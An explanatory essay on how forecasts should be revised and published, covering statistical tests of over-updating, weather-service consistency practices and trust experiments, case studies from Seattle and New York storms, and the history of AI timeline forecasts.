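Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. If the first coin comes up tails, the chance drops to zero, for a movement of 1/16. If it comes up heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 0 or 100%, for a movement of 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16. The first toss is equally likely to be heads or tails, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as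 the initial uncertainty.

Two example forecasts both start at 0.3. The last number in each is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

| Forecasts in order | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 1 | 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 4 × 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.73 | 0.21 |

The forecaster in the top row changed direction twice, but her total movement was close to what she should expect. In the bottom row, the movement was three and a half times the fall in uncertainty, which looks like flip-flopping.

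One sequence proves very little, though. Movement can't be negative, and a correct forecaster's movement must average 0.21, so it can't reach 0.73 more than 29% of the time, but it could still do so quite often. By a sharper formula in Augenblick and Rabin's 2019 working version, a single sequence starting at 0.3 would need a movement of about 2.5 to show with 95% confidence that the forecaster was updating wrongly. That is about 15 moves between 0.3 and 0.7. No single sequence can show that a forecaster moves too little.

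The test therefore needs many questions. Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total movement of at least 3, which takes about 15 settled questions if the forecasts start at 30%, and more than 60 if they start at 5%. Even then, the test often misses forecasters who overreact. In simulations of forecasters who gave each piece of evidence somewhat too much weight, it detected the error 10% of the time with 10 questions, 23% with 30, and 62% with 100. A weather service can collect 100 questions in a winter, but someone who forecasts one epidemic or the arrival of one technology can't, unless she also keeps a record on smaller questions.

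In the same working version, Augenblick and Rabin ran the test on forecasts that 3,408 volunteers made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. These forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. Volunteers whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second, especially if they forecast often. Their pay did not depend on accuracy, so professionals might do better. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much during matches, but only about 1% too much once the researchers excluded very small trades.

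People with less practice do far worse. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, applied the test to a US survey of what people expected to earn and found that movement was more than five times the fall in uncertainty. Errors in the survey answers add movement, but Brown and Chan's simulations suggest that they can't explain all of it.

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in experiments and in betting and financial markets. A forecaster might therefore change her forecast too much in response to minor news and too little when something important happens. Her total movement could still look about right, so she should check her responses to large and small news separately.

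A forecaster can have a good record of accuracy and still change her forecasts too much. Suppose she looks only at the latest run of a weather model each day and ignores the earlier ones. Her forecasts can be perfectly calibrated, but they will swing far more than those of someone who combines the runs. An official who only compared her forecasts with the weather would miss the problem.

For quantities, the test works only if the forecaster also states how uncertain she is. Suppose she forecasts four inches of snow, then six, three and six again, and five inches fall. The squared changes, including the one to the outcome, add up to 4 + 9 + 9 + 1 = 23. If she said on the first day that her typical error was two inches, the total should average about four, the square of two, over many such forecasts, so 23 is high. If she said her typical error was five inches, the total should average 25,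 so 23 is ordinary.

### Flip-flops, jumps and trends

Weather services use simpler measures that need only the forecasts themselves. Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Flip‐Flop Index*, report that forecasters are reluctant to make a change they may have to reverse, or to use automated guidance that seems unstable. The paper's index measures how much a series of forecasts moves back and forth. To calculate it, one adds up the sizes of all the changes, subtracts the difference between the highest and lowest forecast, and divides the result by the number of forecasts minus two.

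In its user guide, ECMWF, the European weather centre, uses short sequences of temperature forecasts for one place and time to distinguish flip-flops from jumps and trends. The index gives these sequences very different scores.

| Pattern | Successive forecasts (°C) | Flip-flop index (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop | 17, 13, 16, 12, 18 | 3.7 |
| Jump | 17, 16, 15, 22 | 1.0 |
| Trend | 18, 16, 16, 15, 14 | 0 |

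In the flip-flop row, the changes add up to 17 degrees and the forecasts range from 12 to 18, a span of six. The difference is 11, and dividing it by three gives 3.7. In the trend row, the changes add up to exactly the span, so the difference is zero.

The index ignores trends because steady movement towards the right answer is desirable. But Nordhaus was worried about forecasts that trend steadily on one occasion after another. The index doesn't distinguish a forecaster who learned something new each day from one who learned everything on the first day and revealed it gradually. It also gives the sequence 17, 17, 17, 24 a score of zero, although a single late change like this may cause the most trouble.

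A low score also does not mean that a forecast is accurate. *Flip-Flop Index*, a tutorial for the scores software package, compares two sets of invented temperature forecasts with identical errors. One set scores above one degree in 19% of cases and the other in 85%. A user who hates reversals could therefore pick the steadier set without losing accuracy.

If each revision responds only to new information and is as likely to go up as down, about half of all revisions will reverse the one before. A week of daily forecasts contains six revisions, and all six would go the same way only about once in 32 weeks. A service whose forecasts almost never changed direction would probably be holding back new information to look steady, so a forecaster shouldn't aim for an index of zero. She could compare her index with the one her own method produces on simulated weather.

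*Forecast inconsistencies*, an ECMWF article, defines a jump as a change larger than half the typical change over the period. Because this threshold depends on the system's own behaviour, some changes will count as jumps however steady the system is. The definition is useful for finding the unusual days in one system's record, but less so for deciding which of two systems is steadier.

A single number can also make a complicated situation look like indecision. *Evaluation of the consistency of ECMWF ensemble forecasts* compares the full range of outcomes in successive forecasts of large-scale weather patterns over the Atlantic and Europe. The largest jumps between forecasts tended to occur seven to nine days ahead. According to the study, an apparent flip-flop in one index may hide a more complex problem of predictability. For example, if the weather could settle into either of two patterns,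 the average forecast may swing between them even though both were possible all along. Forecasters who published the chance of each pattern would have less to explain.

### Why the median date keeps receding

The forecast date of an event that hasn't happened yet can move later year after year without any change in the forecaster's view. Suppose she believes that a technology has a constant hazard rate of 5% a year, meaning that its chance of arriving in the next short interval stays the same for as long as it hasn't arrived. The chance that it arrives within *t* years is then 1 − e^(−0.05*t*), which reaches 50% when *t* is ln 2 / 0.05, or about 13.9 years. Until it arrives, her median is always about 13.9 years ahead.

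| Forecast made at the start of | Median date | Chance of arrival by the start of 2030 | Chance of arrival within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | late 2033 | 39% | 39% |
| 2025 | late 2038 | 22% | 39% |
| 2029 | late 2042 | 5% | 39% |

Between 2020 and 2025, a newspaper that followed the forecaster's median arrival date would report a five-year delay. One that followed the chance of arrival by 2030 would report that it had almost halved. But she has learned only that the technology didn't arrive in those five years, which she had thought likely anyway.

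This doesn't break the rule that changes should average zero. In 2020 she gave the technology a 22% chance of arriving by 2025. If it did, her probability of arrival by 2030 would rise to 100%, and if it didn't, that probability would fall to 22%. The average is 0.22 × 100% + 0.78 × 22%, which is 39%, as the rule requires. But if the technology had arrived, nobody would still be asking when it would, so the people who are still asking always see the forecast that fell.

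Tests of movement fail here for the same reason. If the technology still hasn't arrived by 2030, her yearly forecasts will have fallen from 39% to zero in ten small steps. Their total movement will be about 0.016, compared with a fall in uncertainty of 0.24, so she would seem far too slow to change her forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin describe a similar case, in which a politician will lose the election if he makes a single gaffe. If he makes none, his chance of winning rises a little every day, but those small steps don't show that the forecaster was too slow.

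The drift does not depend on the simplifying assumption of a constant hazard rate. Ruling out the earliest dates moves the median of the remaining ones later or leaves it unchanged. The forecaster in the earlier example had a mode of 2027 and a median of 2030. If 2027 passes without the event and she learns nothing else, her median moves to 2031 or later.

An unchanged median can therefore hide a change of view. If the forecaster with the 5% hazard rate still gave late 2033 as her median in 2025, she must have raised the rate to about 7.8%, which means she had become much more confident that the technology was near.

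The forecaster should report the chance of arrival within a fixed number of years. A ministry that needs three years to set up a regulator would then hear "14% within three years" in both 2020 and 2025, and would correctly conclude that nothing had changed. Planners with a fixed deadline, such as a budget that ends in 2030, also need the chance of arrival by that date, and a reminder that this chance falls as the deadline approaches.

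If the forecaster also gives a median, she can say how much of its movement comes from time alone. She takes the old forecast, removes the years that have passed, and finds the median of what is left. Suppose her median was late 2033 in 2020 and is late 2035 in 2025. Time alone would have moved it to late 2038, so her other reasons made it three years earlier, even though the published median is two years later than before. A bridge from the old forecast to the new one should list the passage of time as a separate entry. Anyone comparing real AI timelines, whose medians have moved in both directions, needs that entry too.

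### Predicting one's own alarm

Early in 2023, many people became much more worried about AI after trying GPT-4, a new model. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, an essay on the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI that escapes human control, Carlsmith (2023) argues that people who expect to react this way to future models should be worried already.

His example concerns GPT-6, which didn't exist at the time. Suppose someone thinks there's an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But because GPT-6 is far away and hard to imagine, she may expect that seeing it would raise her estimate only to 20%, which gives 18% today. When the model arrives and frightens her, she jumps to 50%. She already thought the model would probably be this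 smart, so the jump comes from her failure to predict her own reaction.

Carlsmith shows that nobody should think there is more than a one in *x* chance that their probability will ever grow *x* times as large. If someone at 1% had a 20% chance of reaching 10%, that possibility alone would add 2 percentage points to the average of their possible future forecasts, which should equal their current 1%. So a person at 1% should be at least 90% sure of never reaching 10%. The same limit applies to the probability of avoiding catastrophe, so anyone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

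He tests himself by this standard. In a 2021 report, he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. These estimates imply that once such AI existed, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe. He realized that he expected to be much more worried than that, and soon more than doubled the 5% estimate.

The argument depends on trusting the later reaction. Someone who is afraid of flying knows that she will think a crash more likely once she is on board, but she shouldn't raise her estimate before boarding because of that. Carlsmith raises this example himself and says that whether to trust the later reaction is a judgement call. He tends to trust his future self, who will have seen more. But a person faced with an impressive machine has both more evidence and stronger feelings, and it is hard to tell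 in advance how much of the extra alarm will come from each. A sceptic who thinks that a clever chatbot is little evidence of catastrophic risk can accept all of Carlsmith's arithmetic without changing her forecast.

Growing worry can also be reasonable when the risk depends on something that will probably happen. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, a boat is heading down a river. There's an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill, so the passenger's risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile ahead will say so. She will probably see no sign, and her risk will then rise to 10%. Similarly, someone who thinks that advanced AI is likely but probably safe should expect to become more worried for a while. But the passenger's risk rises by only two points, so a jump to 50% when she sees no sign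 would still need explaining.

Worry can fall predictably too. One reader of the essay objected that if catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year until 2050 and none afterwards, its probability will fall with every safe year, from about 24% in 2023 to 14% by 2035. As in the hazard-rate example, growing calm doesn't prove that the early worriers were wrong. Another reader cited work by Farmer and colleagues to argue that predictable updating isn't always irrational.

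Carlsmith's most serious doubt is whether people's numbers are precise enough for these checks. If someone says the chance of a potato becoming president is one in 10^50, and a moment later says one in 10^40, the limit implies that something almost impossible has happened, when in fact she was just making up small numbers. Larger numbers can also shift because people keep only some of the considerations in mind at a time. Some days Carlsmith can't see how things could go well, and on others the argument for catastrophe seems too specific to be likely. A forecaster whose estimates vary like this could average them over several days before publishing one.

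A forecaster with only one question and no track record can still check her forecast before she next revises it. She can write down what might plausibly happen in the coming year, how likely each possibility is, and what she would forecast in each case. If the average of those forecasts, weighted by likelihood, differs from today's forecast, at least one of her numbers is wrong.

The forecaster may find that today's number is wrong. Carlsmith's advice is to "just say oops" and move at once to the better estimate, even if the old one made such a change unlikely. She should then call the revision a correction. If she raises 5% to 15% a point or two at a time to save face, her forecast will creep like those Nordhaus found, and her audience will act on numbers she no longer believes.

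## Deciding whether to publish a change or hold it back

Forecasters don't always replace a published number as soon as they know it is out of date. Weather forecasters in particular often hesitate because they fear that frequent changes will confuse people and reduce their trust. Forecasters can spread a change over several forecasts, wait to see whether it persists, or publish updates on a schedule.

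Suppose a weather service has told schools to expect ten inches of snow on Wednesday, and the next run of its model gives four. Later runs will give about five inches if the drop is real and return to ten if it is a fluke.

| Policy | Published, if the model gives 10, 4, 5, 5 | Published, if the model gives 10, 4, 10, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every change at once | 10, 4, 5, 5 | 10, 4, 10, 10 |
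| Smooth, moving halfway to each new figure | 10, 7, 6, 5.5 | 10, 7, 8.5, 9.25 |
| Wait until two runs in a row differ from the published figure by at least three inches | 10, 10, 5, 5 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Keep to a schedule, publishing only after the first and fourth runs | 10, 10, 10, 5 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |

For example, a school might close for six inches or more. If the drop is real, a service that publishes at once tells the school after the second run that it can open, while a service that smooths or keeps to its schedule doesn't do so until after the fourth. If the drop is a fluke, only the service that publishes at once tells the school to open and then to close again. The service has to choose a policy after the second run, without knowing whether the drop is real.

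### The case for holding back

One reason to keep a forecast steady is that people see steadiness as a sign of competence (Falk and Zimmermann, 2017, cited in Burgeno). People also think a source should stay consistent when its reputation is at stake.

That belief is sensible when no new information arrives between the two estimates. A jeweller who values a ring at $500 on Monday and $900 on Tuesday probably doesn't know what it is worth. Suppose good jewellers repeat their valuation 90% of the time and bad ones 50%. A customer who initially thought a jeweller equally likely to be good or bad should be about 64% sure he is good if he repeats his valuation. But a weather forecaster gets new data overnight. If the data lead good forecasters to change their number as often as bad ones do, people learn nothing about a forecaster's skill from a repeated forecast.

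People may also expect a forecast to keep moving in the direction it last changed, which Hohle and Teigen (2015) call the trend effect. If a snow forecast rises from four inches to six, for example, they expect it to go on rising. A forecaster who wants to avoid giving that impression might prefer to wait. The effect was weak in Burgeno's snow experiments, though. In the two where she could check for it, at most 12% of participants' own estimates went beyond the latest forecast in the direction of the change.

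The most practical argument is that reversing preparations is disruptive. In Burgeno's task, closing the school loses 2 points and staying open in heavy snow loses 6, so the school should close if the chance of heavy snow, *p*, is above one third. Suppose that changing an announced plan loses another point, because parents have to rearrange childcare twice. After announcing that it will open, the school should close only if 6 × *p* is more than 3, so if *p* is above 50%. After announcing that it will close, it should reopen only if 6 × *p* + 1 is less than 2, so if *p* is below about 17%. Between 17% and 50%, it should keep the plan it has announced.

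This is a good reason for the school to be slow to change its plan, but the school can make that choice itself. If the forecaster holds back the new number, she delays everyone, including a shop that loses nothing by changing its plans and a neighbouring school that hasn't announced anything yet.

### How much trust a change costs

In 2016 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the US National Weather Service, recommended consistent forecasts as good practice. Burgeno and Joslyn found little experimental evidence for that advice, and in 2020 they published three experiments as *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*.

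The participants, psychology students at the University of Washington, advised schools over 24 imaginary weeks. Each week they saw forecasts on Monday and Tuesday for a snowstorm on Wednesday. They decided whether to close, learned how much snow had fallen, and rated their trust in that week's forecasts on a six-point scale. The researchers varied whether Tuesday's forecast differed from Monday's and whether it matched the outcome. Every error was two inches, and always put the forecast and the actual snowfall on opposite sides of the six-inch threshold for closing.

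| | 363 participants | 162 participants | 158 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of trust when the forecast changed (*d*) | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Loss of trust when the forecast was wrong (*d*) | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Average trust in forecasts that changed and proved right | 3.25 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Average trust in forecasts that stayed the same and proved wrong | 2.96 | 3.10 | 3.11 |

The top two rows use Cohen's *d*, a measure of effect size on which 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. Changing a forecast reduced trust in all three experiments, but being wrong reduced it more. Participants trusted changed forecasts that proved right more than unchanged forecasts that proved wrong, although the difference in the experiment with 158 participants was small enough to be due to chance.

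That experiment is also the fairest comparison of changes and errors. In the other two, some changes were too small or didn't cross the six-inch line, so they mattered less to the decision than the errors did. When every change was as large as every error and crossed the line, the effect of changing a forecast roughly doubled. Matching them this way meant that Monday's number had been right in half of the wrong forecasts, so participants may have given the forecaster partial credit.

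Participants relied mainly on the newer forecast, but a change also made them more cautious. In the experiment with 162 participants, when Tuesday's forecast was four inches, they closed schools 23% of the time if Monday's forecast had been different and 9% of the time if it had been the same. When Tuesday's forecast was seven inches, they closed more than 90% of the time either way.

The researchers also expected distrust to build up as forecasts kept changing. They gave each fictitious weather company six forecasts in a row that either all changed or all stayed the same, but trust in the companies whose forecasts changed fell over the six in only one case. Participants seem to have blamed the forecast rather than the company.

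Burgeno and Joslyn conclude that forecasters shouldn't sacrifice accuracy for consistency. This advice rests on comparing a new forecast that proves right with an old one that proves wrong, but a forecaster deciding whether to publish a change doesn't know which will be right. The experiment with 158 participants also covered the case where the old forecast proves right and the new one proves wrong.

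| Average trust (158 participants) | The new number proves right | The old number proves right |
|---|---|---|
| The forecaster publishes the new number | 3.21 | 2.89 |
| The forecaster keeps the old number | 3.11 | 3.70 |

Publishing the new number raises trust by 0.10 points if it is right and lowers trust by 0.81 if the old number was right. Assuming that one of the two is right, publishing raises trust on average only if the forecaster is at least 89% sure of the new number. The same calculation with the other two experiments gives thresholds of about 65% and 75%, though neither included a changed forecast whose earlier number had been right. Forecasters are rarely that sure. In the real forecasts that Burgeno used later, Tuesday's number was exactly right 22% of the time and Monday's 15%.

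The experiments support the researchers' advice less strongly than the researchers suggest, at least if trust is all that matters. But making a good decision matters more to a school than trusting the forecaster. Suppose the published forecast is four inches, the new one is six, and the forecaster thinks the new one has a 60% chance of being right. A school that isn't told about the new forecast stays open and loses 3.6 points on average, while a school that is told closes and loses 2. Holding back the change would protect the forecaster's rating but leave the school worse off.

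The participants also never found out that a company had kept a newer number to itself. In real life people sometimes do.

### Changes that raised trust

In the fourth experiment, published in 2023, Burgeno and Joslyn gave 398 students the forecasts adapted from the February 2017 snowstorm. Changes and errors were no longer always small, and half the students also saw the chance of six or more inches of snow.

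This time changes raised trust. Each extra inch of difference between Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts lowered the odds of a worse trust rating by about 7%. Each extra inch of error raised those odds by about 15%, so errors still had the larger effect. Changes helped more among participants who saw probabilities, lowering the odds by about 10% an inch, compared with 4% for those who saw only inches. Seeing probabilities also reduced the damage from errors.

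One of Burgeno's two explanations is that people take a change as a sign that the forecast is uncertain, so a miss seems less of a failure. Participants expected a wider range of outcomes after a change, by about 0.6 inches for each inch the forecast changed. The benefit was also larger when the forecast missed by more than three inches, which is when a hint of uncertainty would help most. But changes also widened the expected range slightly in the earlier experiments, and trust still fell.

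The other explanation is the trend effect. Most of the changes were upward, and in roughly seven out of ten of these the snowfall exceeded even the higher forecast. If participants expected the rise to continue, they would usually have been right, and they may have given the forecaster some of the credit. This would also explain why changes helped most when the error was large. If the trend effect is the explanation, the result applies to storms that keep growing, not to storms that weaken. Forecasters seem to hold back changes most often when a storm weakens, a point Burgeno bases on unpublished interviews with Weather Service forecasters in Seattle.

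The data can't distinguish between the explanations, and she calls for tests with other storms. She notes that the pairs that changed most tended to include the highest snowfall forecasts, which could alone explain some of participants' extra caution. That caution improved their decisions slightly, but only because most of their mistakes were leaving schools open when they should have closed them. More caution would not help an audience that is already too frightened.

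The four experiments together suggest that an informative change reduces trust only slightly, and may even increase it. But they measured only calculative trust, among students with an average age of about 19 who risked a few dollars over about an hour. Burgeno also suspects that people tolerate changes in advice less well than changes in a predicted amount. She cites a study of Hurricane Katrina which found that conflicting evacuation orders contributed to African American residents' failure to leave.

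### The Seattle windstorm of October 2016

Burgeno's main example of a withheld change is a windstorm that forecasters expected to hit western Washington on Saturday 15 October 2016. In her account, the first warning went out on Wednesday, and by late Friday the chance of extreme winds was clearly falling. Forecasters did not immediately downgrade the public forecast, because they wanted to preserve trust by staying consistent. The extreme winds never came, and critics accused them of exaggerating.

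Cliff Mass, a meteorologist at the University of Washington, gave a different account three days after the storm. In *A Deeper Look at Saturday's Storm*, Mass (2016) writes that on Tuesday and Wednesday the models showed a storm as deep as the Columbus Day Storm of 1962, one of the worst in the region's history. On Thursday almost all of them switched to a much weaker and more compact storm. The Weather Service's Seattle office published the change that morning. It gave a one-in-three chance of a historic windstorm across western Washington and a two-in-three chance that the storm would pass farther offshore, leaving Seattle with the kind of wind it gets a couple of times each season.

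The more likely outcome happened. The storm passed about 60 miles west of where most models had predicted, and gusts in Seattle mostly reached 30 to 40 miles an hour. Thursday's statement had given its readers a good forecast. But some news outlets were still comparing the storm with the 1962 storm, and shoppers were emptying stores, so few people seem to have taken the statement in.

It is also doubtful that forecasters ignored a fading threat on Friday, and they could have kept the warning in place in good faith. Slides by CW3E (2016), a weather research centre at the University of California San Diego, show that the main American global model moved the storm's track closer to shore as Saturday approached. Other models disagreed by 50 to 100 miles. Because the storm was small, a shift of that size was the difference between a disaster and a breezy evening in Seattle.

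The storm did cause damage elsewhere. According to NOAA's account, *The mid-October windstorm in the Pacific Northwest*, gusts reached 70 to 80 miles an hour on the coast, and tens of thousands of people lost power. But a columnist complained in Crosscut's *The Stormpocalypse that wasn't* (2016) that Seattle's public libraries had closed and people had cancelled events. He predicted that the hype would make people more cynical about the next warning. The Seattle forecasters evidently worried about that too. Haglund (2016) quotes their statement in *Weather forecasters explain the mega-storm that wasn't*: "We hope that you do not ignore future warnings or distrust our forecasts".

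In *A Short Comment About the Storm*, written the day after, Mass (2016) blamed the way his profession communicates uncertainty more than he blamed the models. If his account is right, Seattle is a poor example of a withheld change. The forecasters changed the forecast on Thursday, but the public still expected the huge storm forecast on Wednesday. A forecaster who publishes a revision quietly, in a technical statement, may be in the same position as one who publishes nothing.

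### New York, March 2017

The snowstorm of March 2017 is a clearer case of forecasters holding back a change. On Monday 13 March, the Weather Service predicted 18 to 24 inches of snow for New York City. That afternoon its forecasters in Boston, New York, Philadelphia and Washington held a conference call about model runs that showed much less snow. They decided to leave the forecast alone, according to AP's *Weather Service decided last minute not to cut snow forecast*. By late Tuesday afternoon Central Park had a little more than seven inches, with sleet and rain still falling.

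Greg Carbin, chief of forecast operations at the service's Weather Prediction Center, told AP that forecasters had kept the higher amounts "out of extreme caution". He argued that a last-minute cut might have suggested the storm was no longer dangerous, when ice and sleet still threatened New York and Washington. Bob Henson, a private meteorologist, agreed that forecasts that swing back and forth only hurt the public.

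Satterfield (2017), a television meteorologist, defends the decision on different grounds in *Properly Communicating Uncertainty Is Just as Important as Making A Good Forecast*. He cites an old rule against changing a big forecast because of one or two model runs. He argues that models are bad at placing the line between rain and snow, and that the coast would have had its heavy snow if the storm had tracked 50 miles farther east. Metro, a New York newspaper, quoted a Weather Service spokeswoman who similarly said that only some of the forecasts showed the lower totals.

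These defences justify different things. If the forecasters thought the new runs unreliable, 18 to 24 inches could still have been their honest estimate. Carbin's explanation sounds closer to another case, in which they believed the new runs but kept the old number so that people would stay off the roads, and so published a forecast they didn't believe.

A forecaster who overstates the chance of snow to be safe also counts the danger twice. A school that closes at a one-in-three chance of heavy snow has already allowed for a dangerous road being worse than a wasted day. Suppose the true chance is 25%. The school then loses 1.5 points on average by staying open and 2 by closing, so it should open. If the forecaster reports 40% to be safe, the school closes and loses more on average. Carbin's real worry was ice, which he could have forecast directly, for example by announcing that New York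 would now get less snow but more sleet and that the roads would be as dangerous as before.

Keeping the old number may have changed few decisions, since Satterfield estimates that five to eight inches disrupts a city about as much as 10 to 16. But after AP reported the conference call, coverage focused on concealment. Outside the Beltway ran the headline *NWS Revised Forecasts to Smaller Snowstorm But Didn't Tell Public*, and Metro wrote that the service had kept the lower figure "to themselves". Satterfield felt obliged to deny that forecasters had tried to hide the truth. The question in New York was whether the forecasters had been honest, which is a matter of relational trust, whereas Seattle's forecasters had asked people to forgive a wrong forecast, which is a matter of calculative trust. Nobody appears to have surveyed New Yorkers' trust before and after, so the size of the damage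 is unknown.

The service's snowfall forecasts for New York had also been far too high in January 2015. Its director, Louis Uccellini, admitted afterwards that it had not done enough to communicate uncertainty, according to MPR News' *Your local meteorologist* (2015). By 2017 it was publishing maps of the least snow to expect, the most likely amount and the most that could fall, but Satterfield doubts that many people looked at them, and the headline number was still 18 to 24 inches.

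### Smoothing at the National Hurricane Center

Hurricane forecasters routinely smooth changes to their forecasts. In training slides, the National Hurricane Center (2012) tells forecasters that the previous official forecast strongly constrains the current one, and that they normally change a storm's predicted track in small increments. A big change can damage credibility if the next forecast has to go back to the original. The slides advise against sudden changes except when "you really, really have to" make them.

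Hurricane Wilma in 2005 shows the risk of publishing every change in a model's output. Four successive model runs put the storm's position five days ahead anywhere from the Caribbean to northern New England, according to slides from the National Hurricane Conference (2017). A forecaster who followed each run would have kept changing which part of the east coast emergency managers prepared. The slides conclude that confidence in the track was very low, which is more useful for an emergency manager to know than any of the four positions.

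Smoothing can also make a forecast more accurate. Suppose the older run typically misses the landfall point by 100 miles and the newer one by 80. If their errors are unrelated, the best estimate gives the newer run a weight of 100² / (100² + 80²), or about 61%, so the forecast should move about three fifths of the way to the new position.

But successive runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the older run should usually get less weight than this. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the same as the ratio of the newer run's typical error to the older run's (80/100), the older run should get no weight and the forecaster should move all the way to the new position. A service can estimate these figures from its archive.

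The centre's habit seems to work reasonably well. Zelinsky, Onderlinde and colleagues (2024), in *Improved "First-Guess" Forecast Guidance for National Hurricane Center Forecasters*, report that its official forecasts have been as good as or better than the best models in accuracy and in consistency from run to run. They also write that official forecasts must maintain continuity. This does no harm if it means giving old evidence its proper weight. But if forecasters move the forecast 20 miles at a time towards a landfall they already expect 80 miles away, it will change in small steps like those Nordhaus tested, and a town near the new landfall will lose time to evacuate. Applying his test to the centre's archive could show which kind of continuity its forecasters practise.

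### Persistence in European flood alerts

According to an earlier ECMWF user guide, the European Flood Awareness System, which sends flood warnings to national agencies, used to send a formal notification only if three model runs in a row gave at least a 30% chance of a flood of a size expected about once in five years. The flood also had to be more than 48 hours away. Bartholmes (2009) had found that taking past forecasts into account made the system's medium-range forecasts more skilful.

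Requiring a signal in three consecutive runs removes flukes, but it also removes some real warnings. Suppose a false signal appears in 10% of runs and a real flood triggers a signal in 80% of them. If the runs were independent, a false alarm would pass the test only 0.1% of the time, but a real flood would pass on the first three runs only 51% of the time. Real runs resemble one another, so the rule would remove fewer false alarms and fewer real warnings than these figures suggest. The rule also delays warnings. If the model runs twice a day, the third signal comes a day after the first, so a flood has to appear in the forecast at least three days ahead to trigger a formal warning.

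The ECMWF guide for the version released in February 2026 instead requires a probability of at least 50% in a single forecast, though the European Environment Agency still describes the older rule on a product page. A chance that jumps from 20% to 60% can now trigger a notification immediately, whereas the old rule would have required two more runs. A chance that stays at 35% no longer triggers a notification, as it would have under the old rule. This comparison is rough because the two rules calculate the probability differently. One of the system's maps still uses a milder form of persistence, in which ECMWF averages the flood probabilities from the two latest runs.

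If a service can calculate good probabilities, it is better to publish a change when the probability crosses a threshold, because the probability can already reflect how far to trust a single run. Waiting to see whether the change persists in later runs makes more sense when the forecaster has only single values and can't tell how reliable the latest one is.

### Choosing when to publish

The forecaster should settle on her best estimate before she considers when to publish it. That estimate should already give older evidence its proper weight, so she has no reason to smooth it again for appearances. If she is unsure whether to believe a new model run, her probability should reflect that doubt.

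She can then ask whether the change would alter a decision that someone can still make. If the chance of heavy snow has moved from 25% to 40% and the school's threshold is one third, she should publish at once, even if no bulletin is due. If it has moved from 10% to 20%, she can wait for the evening bulletin, unless she knows of other users who act at 15%. A school that has announced a closure also needs to know when the chance of snow drops below the level at which it would reopen, even though a lower forecast seems less urgent.

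Waiting for another run is reasonable only if it arrives before the user has to decide. If the school announces its decision at 8 p.m. and the next run finishes at 6 p.m., waiting does almost no harm. If the run finishes at midnight, the school will decide using a number the forecaster no longer believes, so she should publish what she has and include her doubts: "The latest run cut the total from ten inches to four. We now think about seven is most likely, and four to ten is possible." The New York forecasters could have told people something similar on Monday afternoon. If the storm's track had then shifted, they might have had to raise the forecast again, but the range would still have been right.

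Small changes can add up while she waits, so she should compare each new estimate with the last published number. A probability that rises from 25% to 28%, 31% and then 34% never changes much at once, but it crosses the school's threshold. If she finds a mistake in a published forecast, she should say so immediately rather than wait for the next scheduled update, even if nobody's decision would change, because someone else may find it first and ask how long she has known.

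Delaying a change is also harder than it used to be. When the underlying data are public, a forecaster who waits gives other people the chance to announce the change first. A reader commented under Mass's post that amateurs had seen Saturday's storm depart from the forecast hours before official confirmation.

A schedule is still useful because users know when to look, nobody can accuse the forecaster of choosing a convenient moment, and she has time to work out why the number moved. It also delays updates, since evidence that arrives at a random point in a quarter waits more than six weeks on average for a quarterly release. That delay usually matters little for forecasts of distant events, such as the AI timelines that some groups now update about once a quarter.

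Even then, the forecaster should tell users in advance which changes would make her publish early. Suppose a ministry plans to start setting up a regulator once the chance of a technology arriving within three years passes 20%, and the last quarterly release put the chance at 14%. If new evidence a month later raises it to 17%, she can wait for the next release, but if it rises to 25%, she should tell the ministry that week. Because she announced the 20% trigger beforehand, officials will know that an early release means the forecast has crossed it, not that she has panicked.

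## How AI timeline forecasts have changed since 2020 and how the changes were received

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project, have changed their AI timelines about twenty times between them since 2020. In January 2026, after several newspapers misreported one of the changes, the group published a history of both men's forecasts, with the reason for each change where they could remember it. Outsiders can check this history and the updates since then.

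### The dates and what they refer to

The AI Futures Project reconstructed Kokotajlo's early medians from old posts and his answers on a forecasting website. He was not always forecasting the same event.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | What he was forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Roughly human-level machine intelligence |
| November 2020 | 2030 | The "point of no return" |
| August 2021 | 2029 | His "AI timelines", with no event named |
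| December 2022 | 2027 | The same |
| November 2023 | 2027 | AI able to do 99% of today's fully remote jobs |
| February 2025 | 2028 | AGI |
| April 2025 | 2028 | The "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | AGI |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Top-expert-dominating AI |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Automated coder |
| August 2026 | End of 2028 | Superhuman AI researcher |
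| November 2026 | 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher |

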